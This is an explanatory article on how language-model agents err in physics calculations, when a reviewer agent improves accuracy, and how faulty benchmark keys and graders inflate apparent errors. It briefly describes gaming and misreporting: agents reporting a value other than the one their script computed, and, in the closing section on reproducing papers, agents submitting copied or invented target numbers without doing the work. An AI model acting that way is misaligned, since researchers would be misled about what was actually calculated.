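# Errors by language-model agents in multi-step physics calculations, and whether a reviewer agent catches them

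## Solvers, reviewers and how to tell whether a review helps

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. Physicists and engineers now give these models calculations with many steps, from setting up the equations to running code and reporting a number. A model can make a mistake at any step, and the finished text usually reads just as smoothly when it does. A common remedy is to have a second model review the work before anyone relies on it. The review takes time and computing power, and it can also do harm, because an objection to a correct solution may lead to a wrong one. We therefore need to measure whether a review helps, which requires a few terms and one short formula.

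### One round of solving, review and revision

An *agent* is a language model, of the same kind used in ordinary chat, that runs in a loop. It sends an instruction to another program, reads the result and picks the next step, until it has an answer. The other programs are its *tools*. For physics the important one is the code tool, which runs a script the model wrote and returns whatever the script prints. In *Solver Agent*, Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) describe an agent they built for string theory. It has one tool for algebra and another for numerical work such as integrals and linear algebra, both running Python.

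Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, which a code tool can do for them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *MatSciBench*, gave several models a Python interpreter for college-level problems in materials science. Numerical errors fell, but the gain in overall accuracy could be small. Llama-4-Maverick, for example, went from 67.4% to 70.2%. Morgensztern and colleagues warn that a model can still call the right program with the wrong numbers, and that a tidy record can document a flawed argument.

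The *solver* is the agent that produces the answer. The *reviewer* is a model or agent that reads the solver's work and says whether, and where, it is wrong. In each round, the solver submits a worked solution, and the reviewer reads it along with the problem. If the reviewer passes the solution, the answer stands. If it objects to something, the solver gets its solution back with the objection and produces a new answer, which may be the same as the old one. When the solver's own model does the reviewing, the procedure is called a *self-check*. In either case, the reviewer does not see the *answer key*, meaning the answer that a benchmark or exam counts as correct.

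Real systems vary this scheme considerably. In Solver Agent, one kind of review checks a single step that the solver has identified as pivotal. The reviewer sees only that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and tries to derive the result by another route with its own tools. Another kind checks the whole record, working backwards from the answer to the problem statement. After a rejection, the solver must write a correction and redo everything that depended on the faulty step. The researcher gets an answer only once the whole record passes review. The reviewer has separate instructions, context and tools so that it does not simply repeat the solver's reasoning. Morgensztern and colleagues concede that a reviewer can still miss a defect, just as the solver did.

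In its mathematics branch, *SciAgent* (2025), a system for science Olympiad problems, instead keeps solutions in the loop until they have passed a set number of reviews. Such a loop needs a stopping rule. Anthropic's guide *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends a maximum number of rounds, because a reviewer can go on finding minor faults long after the quality has stopped improving. A baseline is also needed to tell whether the reviewer contributed anything, and the guide recommends getting one by running the task with a single agent first.

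### Why length matters

Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, each comes out right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one error anywhere ruins the result. The chance of a right answer is then 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a solver has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will get about 18% of 20-step calculations wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the chance of a correct answer falls below one half at 69 steps.

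Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how long a task can be. If p is the accuracy per step and s is the lowest acceptable success rate, the longest feasible task has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Small gains in p make much longer tasks feasible. With s at one half, raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the limit from 69 steps to 693.

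The calculation assumes that step accuracy is constant and that no error is ever repaired, and neither assumption holds in general. Sinha and colleagues tested the first with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned an integer to each of a set of five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they ran this way, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of them contained errors. The more errors there were in those turns, the worse a model did at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by earlier errors, and GPT-5 in that mode managed more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

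Other work shows that long chains need not fail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports achieving this result by splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a chain of 196 dependent tool calls that computes an MD5 checksum as evidence that compounding errors do not set a hard limit. Both tasks come with their steps already defined, whereas a large part of the work in a physics derivation is finding the right way to divide it into steps. The 82% figure is best read as a baseline that real solvers can fall above or below.

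Compounding does explain why a reviewer might be worth using. In a small mathematical model by Wang and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each further step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending in irreversible failure. If errors are never corrected, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each faulty step has a 25% chance of recovery, about six in ten survive. These figures are computed illustrations, not observations.

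Their data on actual failures support the same conclusion. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the first fault typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Most of the runs were general research questions, not physics, and a language model annotated them, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. Still, a reviewer reading those records could usually have found evidence of the error before the run failed.

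### Four errors on one problem

A textbook problem reproduced by Siddique, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *PhysicsEval*, asks how many photons the Sun emits per second, on the simplifying assumption that all its light has a single wavelength. The given values are a power P of 3.9×10²⁶ W and a wavelength λ of 550 nm. One photon carries the energy hc/λ, where h is Planck's constant and c the speed of light. The power is the number of photons per second, R, times the energy of each, so

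R = Pλ/(hc) = (3.9×10²⁶ × 550×10⁻⁹) / (6.626×10⁻³⁴ × 3.00×10⁸) ≈ 1.08×10⁴⁵ per second.

Short as it is, the problem has room for four quite different errors.

The solver makes a **unit error** when it enters λ = 550 without converting nanometres to metres. The formula then uses a wavelength of 550 metres, which is that of a radio wave, and gives 1.08×10⁵⁴, too large by a factor of 10⁹.

**Sign error.** The solver converts nanometres to metres but drops the minus sign in the exponent, so λ becomes 550×10⁹ m, between three and four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The result is too large by a factor of 10¹⁸.

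The solver replaces the stated power with 3.83×10²⁶ W, a figure for the Sun's output that it could easily have learned in training. This is a *reference value*, a number brought in from outside the calculation. The result is 1.06×10⁴⁵, less than 2% below the value in the answer key.

A result is **misreported** when the script computes R correctly but the agent reports some other value. The agent might quote the energy of one photon, 3.6×10⁻¹⁹. Or, if the script tried several wavelengths, the agent might copy the value for 500 nm, 9.8×10⁴⁴.

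Physicists have two quick tests for a result like this. One is a dimensional check, which tests whether the units on the right-hand side combine into the units the answer should have. Here watts times metres, divided by joule-seconds times metres per second, gives "per second", as it should. Nanometres and metres are both lengths, and the formula's dimensions don't depend on the number used for λ, so the check catches neither the unit slip nor the sign slip. A stricter version, which carries every unit through the arithmetic, would catch the unit slip if the solver had written "550 nm" but would miss it if the solver had written "550 m". A dimensional check does catch an inverted formula, or the energy of one photon in joules reported in place of a rate.

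A magnitude check tests whether a number is a plausible size. A photon of visible light carries a few times 10⁻¹⁹ J, and 10²⁶ divided by 10⁻¹⁹ is 10⁴⁵. Comparing the answers with that estimate reveals both slips and the photon energy presented as a rate. It doesn't reveal the substituted power or the rate copied from the 500 nm line, which is off by 9%.

Neither a dimensional check nor a plausibility check reveals a missing factor of 2, because 2 has no dimensions and 2.2×10⁴⁵ looks as plausible as 1.1×10⁴⁵. Such factors are common in physics, from the half in kinetic energy to a diameter used as a radius, and a reviewer can find them only by following the derivation. Automatic checks have the same limitation. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026) describes a system that writes physics problems and tests the solutions by running code. The system verifies numbers and units, but the paper still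 lists a car accelerating at 20 times the acceleration of gravity as a residual risk.

The substituted input also complicates grading. A numerical answer rarely matches the answer key to the last digit, so graders allow a *tolerance*, which Zhang and colleagues set at 5%. Under such a rule, 1.06×10⁴⁵ counts as right, even though the solver substituted an input and so answered a slightly different question. A reviewer that objects to the substitution has found a real fault, but its objection will count as a false alarm. Siddique and colleagues instead grade with a written rubric that deducts marks for using input data other than what the problem implies.

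In *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) had experts award half a point for each correct step, because grading only the final number would give no points to a sound solution with one miscalculation at the end and full marks to a right number reached for wrong reasons. Step-by-step marking takes trained people a long time, however, and the experts' independent scores typically differed by about half a point.

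How common calculation slips are depends on the difficulty of the problem. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 wrong solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 to Olympiad-level problems. Purely numerical errors made up 6% and algebraic errors 18%. Roughly two thirds came earlier, when the model misread the physical situation or the diagram, or applied a law where it did not hold. When a solution was sound until the last line, the error there was typically a wrongly substituted number, a wrong sign or a faulty simplification. A reviewer that only rechecks the arithmetic would therefore miss most of the errors on hard problems.

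Plausible errors are also harder to notice than obvious ones. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Obada Kraishan on agents whose tools had been made to fail. The agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 59% when it returned a plausible but wrong value.

### Detection, false alarms and precision

An answer is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it. The table shows these four cases for an invented example of 1,000 answers from a solver that is right 60% of the time.

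| | Answer is wrong | Answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | 240 (error caught) | 60 (false alarm) |
| **Reviewer passes it** | 160 (false acceptance) | 540 (correct approval) |
| **Total** | 400 | 600 |

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags, here 240 of 400, or 0.6. The *false alarm rate* is the share of right answers that it flags, 60 of 600, or 0.1. *Precision* is the share of its objections that point to a real error, 240 of 300, or 0.8.

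Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate is informative on its own, because a reviewer that objects to everything has a perfect detection rate and one that approves everything never raises a false alarm. Precision, unlike these two rates, depends on how many of the solver's answers were wrong, because it combines both columns of the table. If the solver improves and the reviewer stays the same, precision falls.

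A table of this sort counts a wrong answer as caught whenever the reviewer flags it, even if the reviewer objects to a harmless line and the real error is elsewhere. Precision can therefore be lower when measured per objection instead of per answer. An objection to the wrong line is also less likely to lead the solver to the right answer.

### Accuracy after review

Let A be the solver's accuracy before review, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Let r be the chance that a flagged wrong answer is right after revision, and h the chance that a flagged right answer is wrong after revision. Assume that answers the reviewer passes don't change.

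The wrong answers make up a share 1−A of the total. The reviewer flags a fraction d of them and the solver repairs a fraction r of those, so review adds (1−A)·d·r to the right answers. The right answers make up a share A. The reviewer flags a fraction f of them and the solver spoils a fraction h of those, which takes away A·f·h. Accuracy after review is therefore

A′ = A + (1−A)·d·r − A·f·h

With the hypothetical values d = 0.6, r = 0.7, f = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the gain for the solver in the table (A = 0.60) is 0.40 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168 and the loss is 0.60 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.018. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75%.

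If the same reviewer checks a solver that is right 95% of the time, only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The reviewer flags 30 of them, and the solver corrects 21. The reviewer also flags 95 of the 950 right answers, and the solver makes 28 or 29 of those wrong. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 94%. Precision falls from 0.80 to 0.24, which means about three in four objections are mistaken.

The gain and loss from review cancel at A = d·r/(d·r + f·h), which here is 0.42/0.45, or about 93%. Review helps when A is below this break-even point and hurts when A is above it. The break-even point depends on the ratio of d·r to f·h, and for a strong solver, false alarms matter at least as much as detections.

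The formula refines one from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of self-checks. The study measured how often a right answer stays right (1−f·h here) and how often a wrong one becomes right (d·r). On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B lost 8% of its right answers in the self-check and repaired 45% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo lost only 3% of its right answers and repaired 24% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had far more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. Both models are now old, but the arithmetic still applies.

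Telling the reviewer to be stricter does not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for errors in its answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 45% to 48%, but the share of right answers it made wrong rose from 8% to 22%. With those figures, the formula gives an accuracy of about 69%, lower than with no review.

Newer models also both correct and spoil answers when the answers are hard to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested self-checks on logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. These solutions are easy to check by substituting the values, and across five models the self-check turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are harder to check,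 Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points, and over a quarter of the answers that had been right became wrong.

Physics falls between the two. A solver can check the photon rate R by multiplying it by hc/λ, which should give the Sun's power, but this check also passes when λ is wrong by a factor of a billion, because the same λ is used in both calculations. Zhang and colleagues, who studied materials problems similar to textbook physics, found no reliable gain from self-checks and saw the models raise false criticisms and make incorrect repairs.

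The formula makes two simplifications. First, r combines two steps that can fail separately. After a correct objection, the solver has to change its answer (*uptake*, the subject of a separate test on 4,181 problems), and the change has to lead to the right result. Second, the formula holds d and r fixed while A varies. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as distinct abilities, found that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one did. The proposed explanation is that a strong model has already avoided the shallow mistakes, so the ones left are deep. If so, the example above overstates the benefit of review for the 95% solver. Halving d·r for that solver lowers its accuracy after review to about 93%.

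Repeating the review round does not remove the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same kind of equation repeatedly and shows that accuracy on a question converges to a fixed value. With the illustrative numbers, and treating all questions alike, that value is the break-even point of 93%. The weaker solver's accuracy rises towards it, from 60% to 75% to 83%, and the stronger solver's accuracy falls towards it.

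More reviewers catch more wrong answers but also flag more right ones, so adding them doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Suppose five independent reviewers check each answer, and a single objection sends it back. Compared with one reviewer, the chance of catching a wrong answer rises from 60% to 99%, and the chance of flagging a right one rises from 10% to 41%. With r and h unchanged, one such round raises the 60% solver's accuracy to 80% but lowers the 95% solver's to 87%. Copies of one model are hardly independent, so real panels would add fewer detections and fewer false alarms than this.

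All of these quantities depend on knowing which answers are wrong. A solver that scores 95% has 50 of its 1,000 answers marked wrong, but if the answer key has mistakes in 20 of its 1,000 entries, up to 20 of those 50 answers could be correct. A reviewer that accepted the correct ones would be right, but the table would count them as false acceptances.

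## How many answers marked wrong are really wrong: the Yale audit

When a physics benchmark marks a strong solver's answer wrong, the benchmark is usually at fault. Ansari, Sun and colleagues concluded this in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), after a team of physicists, most of them at Yale University, checked questions from six widely used benchmarks. Their counts show how much marking errors can distort a reviewer's measured detection rate.

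### What the physicists checked

Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics has undergraduate problems, PHYBench goes up to Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics has more advanced ones. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam; CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory; and CritPt, with research-level problems from most areas of physics. The audit covered only questions posed entirely in text, and only the final answer counted.

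The solver was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. On four of the benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions on which the benchmark's own grader had rejected every attempt. The solver had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. Ansari and colleagues had no original marks for individual questions on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, so the auditors reviewed all 50 questions in the first and 56 of the 70 in the second.

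Each case got one label. A *model error* is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct answer key. A *grader error* is a right answer rejected by the grader, the program or model that compares answers with the key. A *benchmark error* is a defect in the question or the key, such as a missing assumption or a wrong result.

| Benchmark | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
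|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| **All six** | **308** | **19** | **95** | **194** |

Only 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%, were the solver's own errors. But the total includes flawed questions from CritPt and CMT-Benchmark regardless of how the solver answered them, so some of those 51 benchmark errors did not cause an answer to be marked wrong.

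The other four benchmarks give a cleaner figure, which is the one the press reported. The graders rejected 250 answers on these benchmarks, 143 because of errors in the benchmark, 95 because of errors by the grader and 12 because the model was wrong. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports the 12 in 250 next to the statement that the researchers re-graded six tests, which wrongly suggests that the figure covers all six.

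### Why bad marking matters most for good solvers

Suppose a solver gets a share e of the questions wrong, and the grading rejects a share m of its right answers. If no wrong answer slips through, the measured error rate is

e + (1 − e)·m

If m = 5%, a solver that is wrong 40% of the time shows an error rate of 43%, and 93% of its answers marked wrong really are wrong. With the same m, a solver that is wrong 2% of the time shows an error rate of 6.9%, and only 29% of its answers marked wrong really are wrong. Marking mistakes that have little effect on a weak solver's measured error rate can therefore account for most of a strong solver's apparent errors.

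On some benchmarks m was far above 5%. The auditors judged that 74 of the sampled PRISM-Physics questions were sound and that the solver answered all 74 correctly, but the grader rejected 48 of those answers.

Marks like these would make a perfect reviewer appear to miss most errors. If we leave out the 143 flawed questions, 107 of the rejected answers remain, and 12 of them are wrong. A reviewer that flagged exactly those 12 would have a measured detection rate of 11%, because the 95 right answers it passed would count as false acceptances.

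### A rope, a honeycomb and four stars

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top ball to a lower one makes an angle θ with the vertical for which cos θ = √(2/3) and sin θ = 1/√3. Three contact forces N hold up the top ball, so 3N cos θ = P and N = P/√6. Each contact force pushes a lower ball outwards with N sin θ = P/(3√2). The two straight stretches of rope that leave a ball are 60° apart and together pull it inwards with 2T cos 30° = √3·T. Setting the two equal gives

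T = P/(3√6)

This was the solver's answer. The key has the equivalent T = √6·P/18, with numerator and denominator multiplied by √6. Both are about 0.136 P. PHYBench's grader scores an answer by how much editing would turn its formula into the key's, and it gave this one zero points. Comparing the two formulas at a numerical value of P would have avoided the mistake.

The Kitaev problem, from CritPt, has a defect in the question itself. The Kitaev honeycomb model describes quantum spins on a honeycomb lattice, where each spin interacts with its three neighbours. The solver must find, among other things, the lowest energy to three decimal places when every interaction strength is 1, but the problem doesn't give the formula for the energy. Some physicists write the model with Pauli matrices σ and others with spin operators S, which are half as large. Each term in the energy is a product of two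 of these, and (σ/2)(σ/2) = σσ/4, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

Each answer is right under its own convention, and checking units would not distinguish them. The auditor fixed the question by writing out the formula with Pauli matrices. A reviewer given the original version could fairly have asked the solver to state its convention, but could not fairly have called the number wrong.

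Sometimes the answer key is wrong. A question in HLE-Physics asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are those between pairs of stars. The key gives −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine never exceeds 1. The solver answered 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The auditor agreed and found that the key's algebra was correct but its last line contained an arithmetic error. In a multiple-choice question from PRISM-Physics, the key gives 33 nanoseconds for the flight time of an electron, though the question contains no distance or timing data. The solver replied that the information was insufficient, and the grader marked it wrong.

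### Scores before and after correction

The auditors dropped flawed questions from four of the benchmarks and repaired them where they could in the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose on all six after these changes. Each score is an average over four attempts per question, except the CritPt score before correction, which is an average over five.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
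|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% |

None of these pairs is a strict comparison. On HLE-Physics, the auditors removed 86 questions, all ones where the grader had rejected every answer. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 right answers per attempt. If all 95 fell on the remaining 116 questions, the score would be 82% with no change in any answer or mark. Dropping questions could therefore account for the whole rise. That doesn't make the rise false, since a question with a defective key shouldn't count against anyone. But flawed questions stayed in if the solver happened to match the key, because the auditors had no reason to check them.

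CMT-Benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison, because Ansari and colleagues used the same grader both times and dropped only one question. But they rewrote the question or its answer key for 29 of the remaining 49. They say the repairs state missing assumptions without making the physics easier, though whether the physics is easier is a matter of judgement.

The two CritPt scores were measured under very different conditions. The 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks, which used 70 problems and the official keys. Those keys are not public, so the auditors wrote their own by solving the problems themselves. On the 56 problems they reviewed, the solver scored 82.6% before any questions were repaired, and 87.5% after the repairs and two exclusions. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the keys, the grading or the choice of problems, but it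 is impossible to say how much comes from each without the official keys. Ansari and colleagues cite a separate effort by Anthropic that gives some support for the higher score. Experts corrected 31 CritPt problems, and Anthropic's own model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

After correction, the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model working without tools, rose from 24% to 39% on HLE-Physics and from 5% to 28% on CritPt. The model still makes many real errors, so the 6% share of model errors should not be applied to weaker solvers.

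### The errors that remained

After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol had fewer than two of its four attempts accepted on 45 questions. Ansari and colleagues found several patterns in these questions, but arithmetic errors were not one of them.

In one pattern, the solver gets the right intermediate results but then **answers a related question** instead of the one asked. An HLE-Physics problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three vacuum diagrams, drawings that stand for terms in a quantum field theory calculation. All four attempts found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. Physicists often need these reciprocals, but the problem didn't ask for them. In a problem on light from a sodium lamp, all four attempts used the one wavelength they were told to exclude.

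The solver also **overlooks cases that the question allows**. One CMT-Benchmark question allows the hopping strength t, which sets how readily electrons move between sites, to be zero. At t = 0 the electrons can't move and the material can't superconduct, but all four attempts accepted the claim that it does. On a CritPt problem, all four attempts left out a complex phase in the parameters that describe how particles respond to light. One of them stated that it was assuming the parameters were real numbers, an assumption that can change the sign of the result.

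Other errors came from **using a correct result outside its scope**. In a theoretical particle physics calculation, three of the four attempts took an extra minus sign from a published paper. The paper is correct, but it computes a related quantity, and the sign doesn't belong in the one the question asks for. A reviewer that looked up the paper would find the same minus sign, and would have to notice that the paper computes a different quantity to catch the error.

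Running the solver several times and comparing the answers is a low-compute alternative to a reviewer, but it would have failed on most of these examples because the solver repeated the same mistake across attempts.

### How far to trust the auditors

Physics PhD students labelled the rejected answers on the four benchmarks that had any. Two of them independently reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and chose the same label in 140, or 71%. A third review settled the other 56. Most of the disagreements were about whether the grader or the benchmark was at fault, which doesn't affect the number of solver errors. In 22 cases, one auditor attributed the error to the solver and the other did not. Even if all 22 had been labelled solver errors, the total would have been at most 34 of the 250, or 14%.

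The rules favour the solver by counting a case as a benchmark error whenever the question or answer key is defective, even if the solver's answer is also wrong. The auditors also saw a preliminary review written by an AI model before they decided, which may have influenced them.

A larger gap is that nobody audited the 252 questions on these four benchmarks that the solver had passed. A wrong answer that matched a wrong key, or that a lenient grader accepted, would not appear in the counts. The repeat runs suggest there may have been some. On PRISM-Physics, the solver had been marked correct on all 74 retained questions, but when it tried them again under a different grader, it failed three of them on all four attempts. On UGPhysics, it had been marked correct on 81 of 82, and it then failed five on all four attempts. Either the first grader accepted some wrong answers, the second rejected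 some right ones, or the solver was lucky the first time.

### Error counts without an audited key

Models scored much lower on the PHYSELITE benchmark of August 2026, where the best of 18, Grok-4.2, reached 33.7%. Lower scores are to be expected, because Xu and colleagues included problems with diagrams, gave the models no tools in the main test and used somewhat older models than the Yale team did.

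They also recorded where each solution first goes wrong. The first faulty step was on average step 2.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about step 1.4 for weaker open models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, failed at the first step in 96.8% of cases. Opus 4.6 had the highest share of solutions that failed only at the last step, at 7.8%. These results fit the sample of 100 wrong Opus answers described earlier, in which the most common errors were misreading the situation (31%) and misapplying a law (25%).

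The boundaries between the error types are loose. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the solver has to find how much energy it takes to free an electron from a metal, and it reads an orbit radius of 18 cm as 18 m. Their definitions count unit conversion mistakes as numerical, but they classify this one as algebraic. The solver's final answer also doesn't follow from anything it had written. The wrong radius makes the electron's kinetic energy 10,000 times too large, about 6,400 electronvolts. Subtracting that from the incoming photon's 3.5 electronvolts gives a large negative number, but the solver reported 1.3 electronvolts.

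Xu and colleagues audited PHYSELITE's answer keys only in part. They compared 800 randomly chosen problems with the scanned originals and read the solutions for missing or inconsistent steps, and found no errors in either check. They do not describe anyone solving the problems afresh, which is how the Yale auditors established their keys for CritPt, so a faithful copy of a wrong solution could pass. One sample solution in their paper ends with a coefficient of (π/2)·√(√3), which is about 2.07, but gives its value as 3.083. The source material includes past competition papers, and even official Olympiad solutions can contain mistakes, as a later section shows for 2025.

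The classification of the 100 wrong answers has no category for a faulty key or a mistaken grader, so any such case is counted as a solver error. Nobody knows how many of these cases there are. Because the solver misses more than two thirds of the problems, the formula above suggests that most of the 100 would still be real errors even if a modest share of the keys were wrong, and the broad pattern would probably hold.

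The 2025 thermodynamics study tested even older models and is now mainly of historical interest. The strongest in the full test were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loubet and colleagues wrote the problems, and experts marked the working by hand, so a right answer in an unusual form was unlikely to be marked wrong. The experts recorded one penalty for every half point lost and assigned it to a type of error.

On 13 simple problems, each run three times, GPT-4o lost 40 half points, with 21 for wrong assumptions, 8 for numerical errors, 6 for sign errors and 5 for wrong equations. On nine harder problems it lost 264, including 156 for losing track of the context, 71 for wrong assumptions, and one each for numerical and sign errors. Le Chat, a model from the French company Mistral, had no Python interpreter, and 47 of the 88 half points it lost on the simple problems were for arithmetic errors. One early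 misunderstanding can lose points throughout the rest of a solution, so these counts don't show how many separate mistakes each model made.

All five models got one simple problem wrong in all three runs. The problem describes a process without heat exchange but doesn't say the process is reversible, and every model assumed it was. Some models also replaced the fluid properties given in the problem with values from an unnamed source, the same error as the substituted solar power in the photon example.

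### When the solver corrects the key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics research. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. The paper reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working as an agent with web search and code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each.

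Press accounts give the score both as 49 of 50 and as nearly 90%. The two figures belong to different stages of the same test. As Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, tells it, Astra first scored nearly 90% against the answers that the human experts had supplied. The researchers then showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the errors were in the human solutions. Chandra and colleagues confirm that the experts found subtle mistakes in their own work, and that once they had fixed them, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. The final figure is therefore 49 of 50, or 98%. (A third figure, 46 of 50, is Astra's score without web search.)

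Chandra and colleagues say that "several" answer keys were wrong but don't give a number. If "nearly 90%" means 44 of 50, correcting the keys lowered the measured error rate from 12% to 2%, and five of the six apparent errors were errors in the key. No agent solved the one remaining problem, which is to find the equation behind a plotted curve and involves some play on the wording. In the post *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026), one of the Yale authors, notes that Astra scores at most 32% on CritPt as originally graded.

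Each agent ran only once on TheoPhysEval, so a difference of a few problems may be due to chance. After the final runs, the researchers found two questions that, like the Kitaev problem, did not specify a convention, and they accepted every convention the agents had chosen. They describe rechecking the answer keys that differed from Astra's answers, so a wrong key that matched Astra's answer would have stayed in place.

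The other agents' errors resemble those the Yale team found. Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, took the starting data for one problem from a related paper, although the question specified different data. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took formulas from a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime and applied them unchanged to a four-dimensional one. GLM solved fewer problems with web search (21) than without it (26), largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

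Astra's dispute with the experts was also a small test of whether a solver would give in to a mistaken objection. The researchers questioned Astra on the assumption that it was wrong, but it kept its correct answers, at least on this handful of problems. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote one of the faulty keys, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check his old papers for errors, about one a day, and that it comments on nearly every one. He doesn't say how many of those comments turned out to be right.

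## Invented and copied numbers: reproducing published physics results

An agent reproducing a published calculation can usually see the answer, unlike one solving an exam problem, because the paper reports the numbers the agent is supposed to obtain. The agent can therefore submit the right number, or a believable one, without doing the calculation. A reviewer that only checks whether the final number looks right will not catch this.

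### Thirty papers to reproduce

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 published papers from 11 subfields of physics, including quantum optics, plasma physics and nuclear physics. More than 20 research groups at Peking University chose papers whose main results come from simulations or other heavy numerical work. Experts first reproduced each paper's results and kept their own code and data as the standard for grading.

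The agent receives the paper and a description of the required output. It must work out the method, write and run the program, and submit tables of numbers that match the paper's figures. It works in a sealed environment with 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of 13 minutes to six hours, depending on the task. A second agent then grades the work against the experts' version but never returns it for correction. The numbers count for 60% of the score, the code for 30%, and understanding the method and submitting the required files for 5% each. Scores are averaged over each agent's three attempts at each task.

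| Agent | Method | Code | Numbers | Files | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI Codex | 78% | 43% | 21% | 92% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72% | 36% | 16% | 90% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 62% | 22% | 11% | 81% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 63% | 19% | 9% | 84% | 19% |
| Minimax 2.7 in OpenCode | 56% | 16% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 51% | 19% | 11% | 67% | 18% |

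The best agent scored 78% for understanding the papers and 21% for reproducing their numerical results. No agent fully reproduced any paper, which required scoring more than 90% on all four parts. The best agent's overall score of 34% slightly overstates how well it reproduced results, because 8.5 of those points come from describing the method and handing in files.

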